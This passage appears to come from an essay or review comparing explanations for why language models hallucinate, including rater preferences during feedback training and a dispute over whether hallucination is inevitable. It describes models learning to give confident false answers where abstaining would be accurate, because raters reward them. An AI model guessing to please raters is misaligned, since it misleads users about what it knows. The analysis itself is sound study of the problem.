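Most of these explanations are compatible. A base model may lack a fact, demonstrations may teach it to answer anyway, and raters may then miss the false answer or prefer it to an abstention. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes three explanations as complementary: Kalai and colleagues' statistical argument, the effects of human feedback, and Xu and colleagues' proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their disagreement with Xu and colleagues seems to depend mainly on whether an abstention counts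 as a failure.

Failure to check and a preference for detail may each explain some of the errors in a finished model, but they can't both explain why a particular rater chose a particular false claim, because the rater either noticed the error or didn't. Imitation and interference are also competing explanations for why a model loses facts it once had, but both can operate in the same training run. Only imitation explains why a model guesses about facts it never learned.
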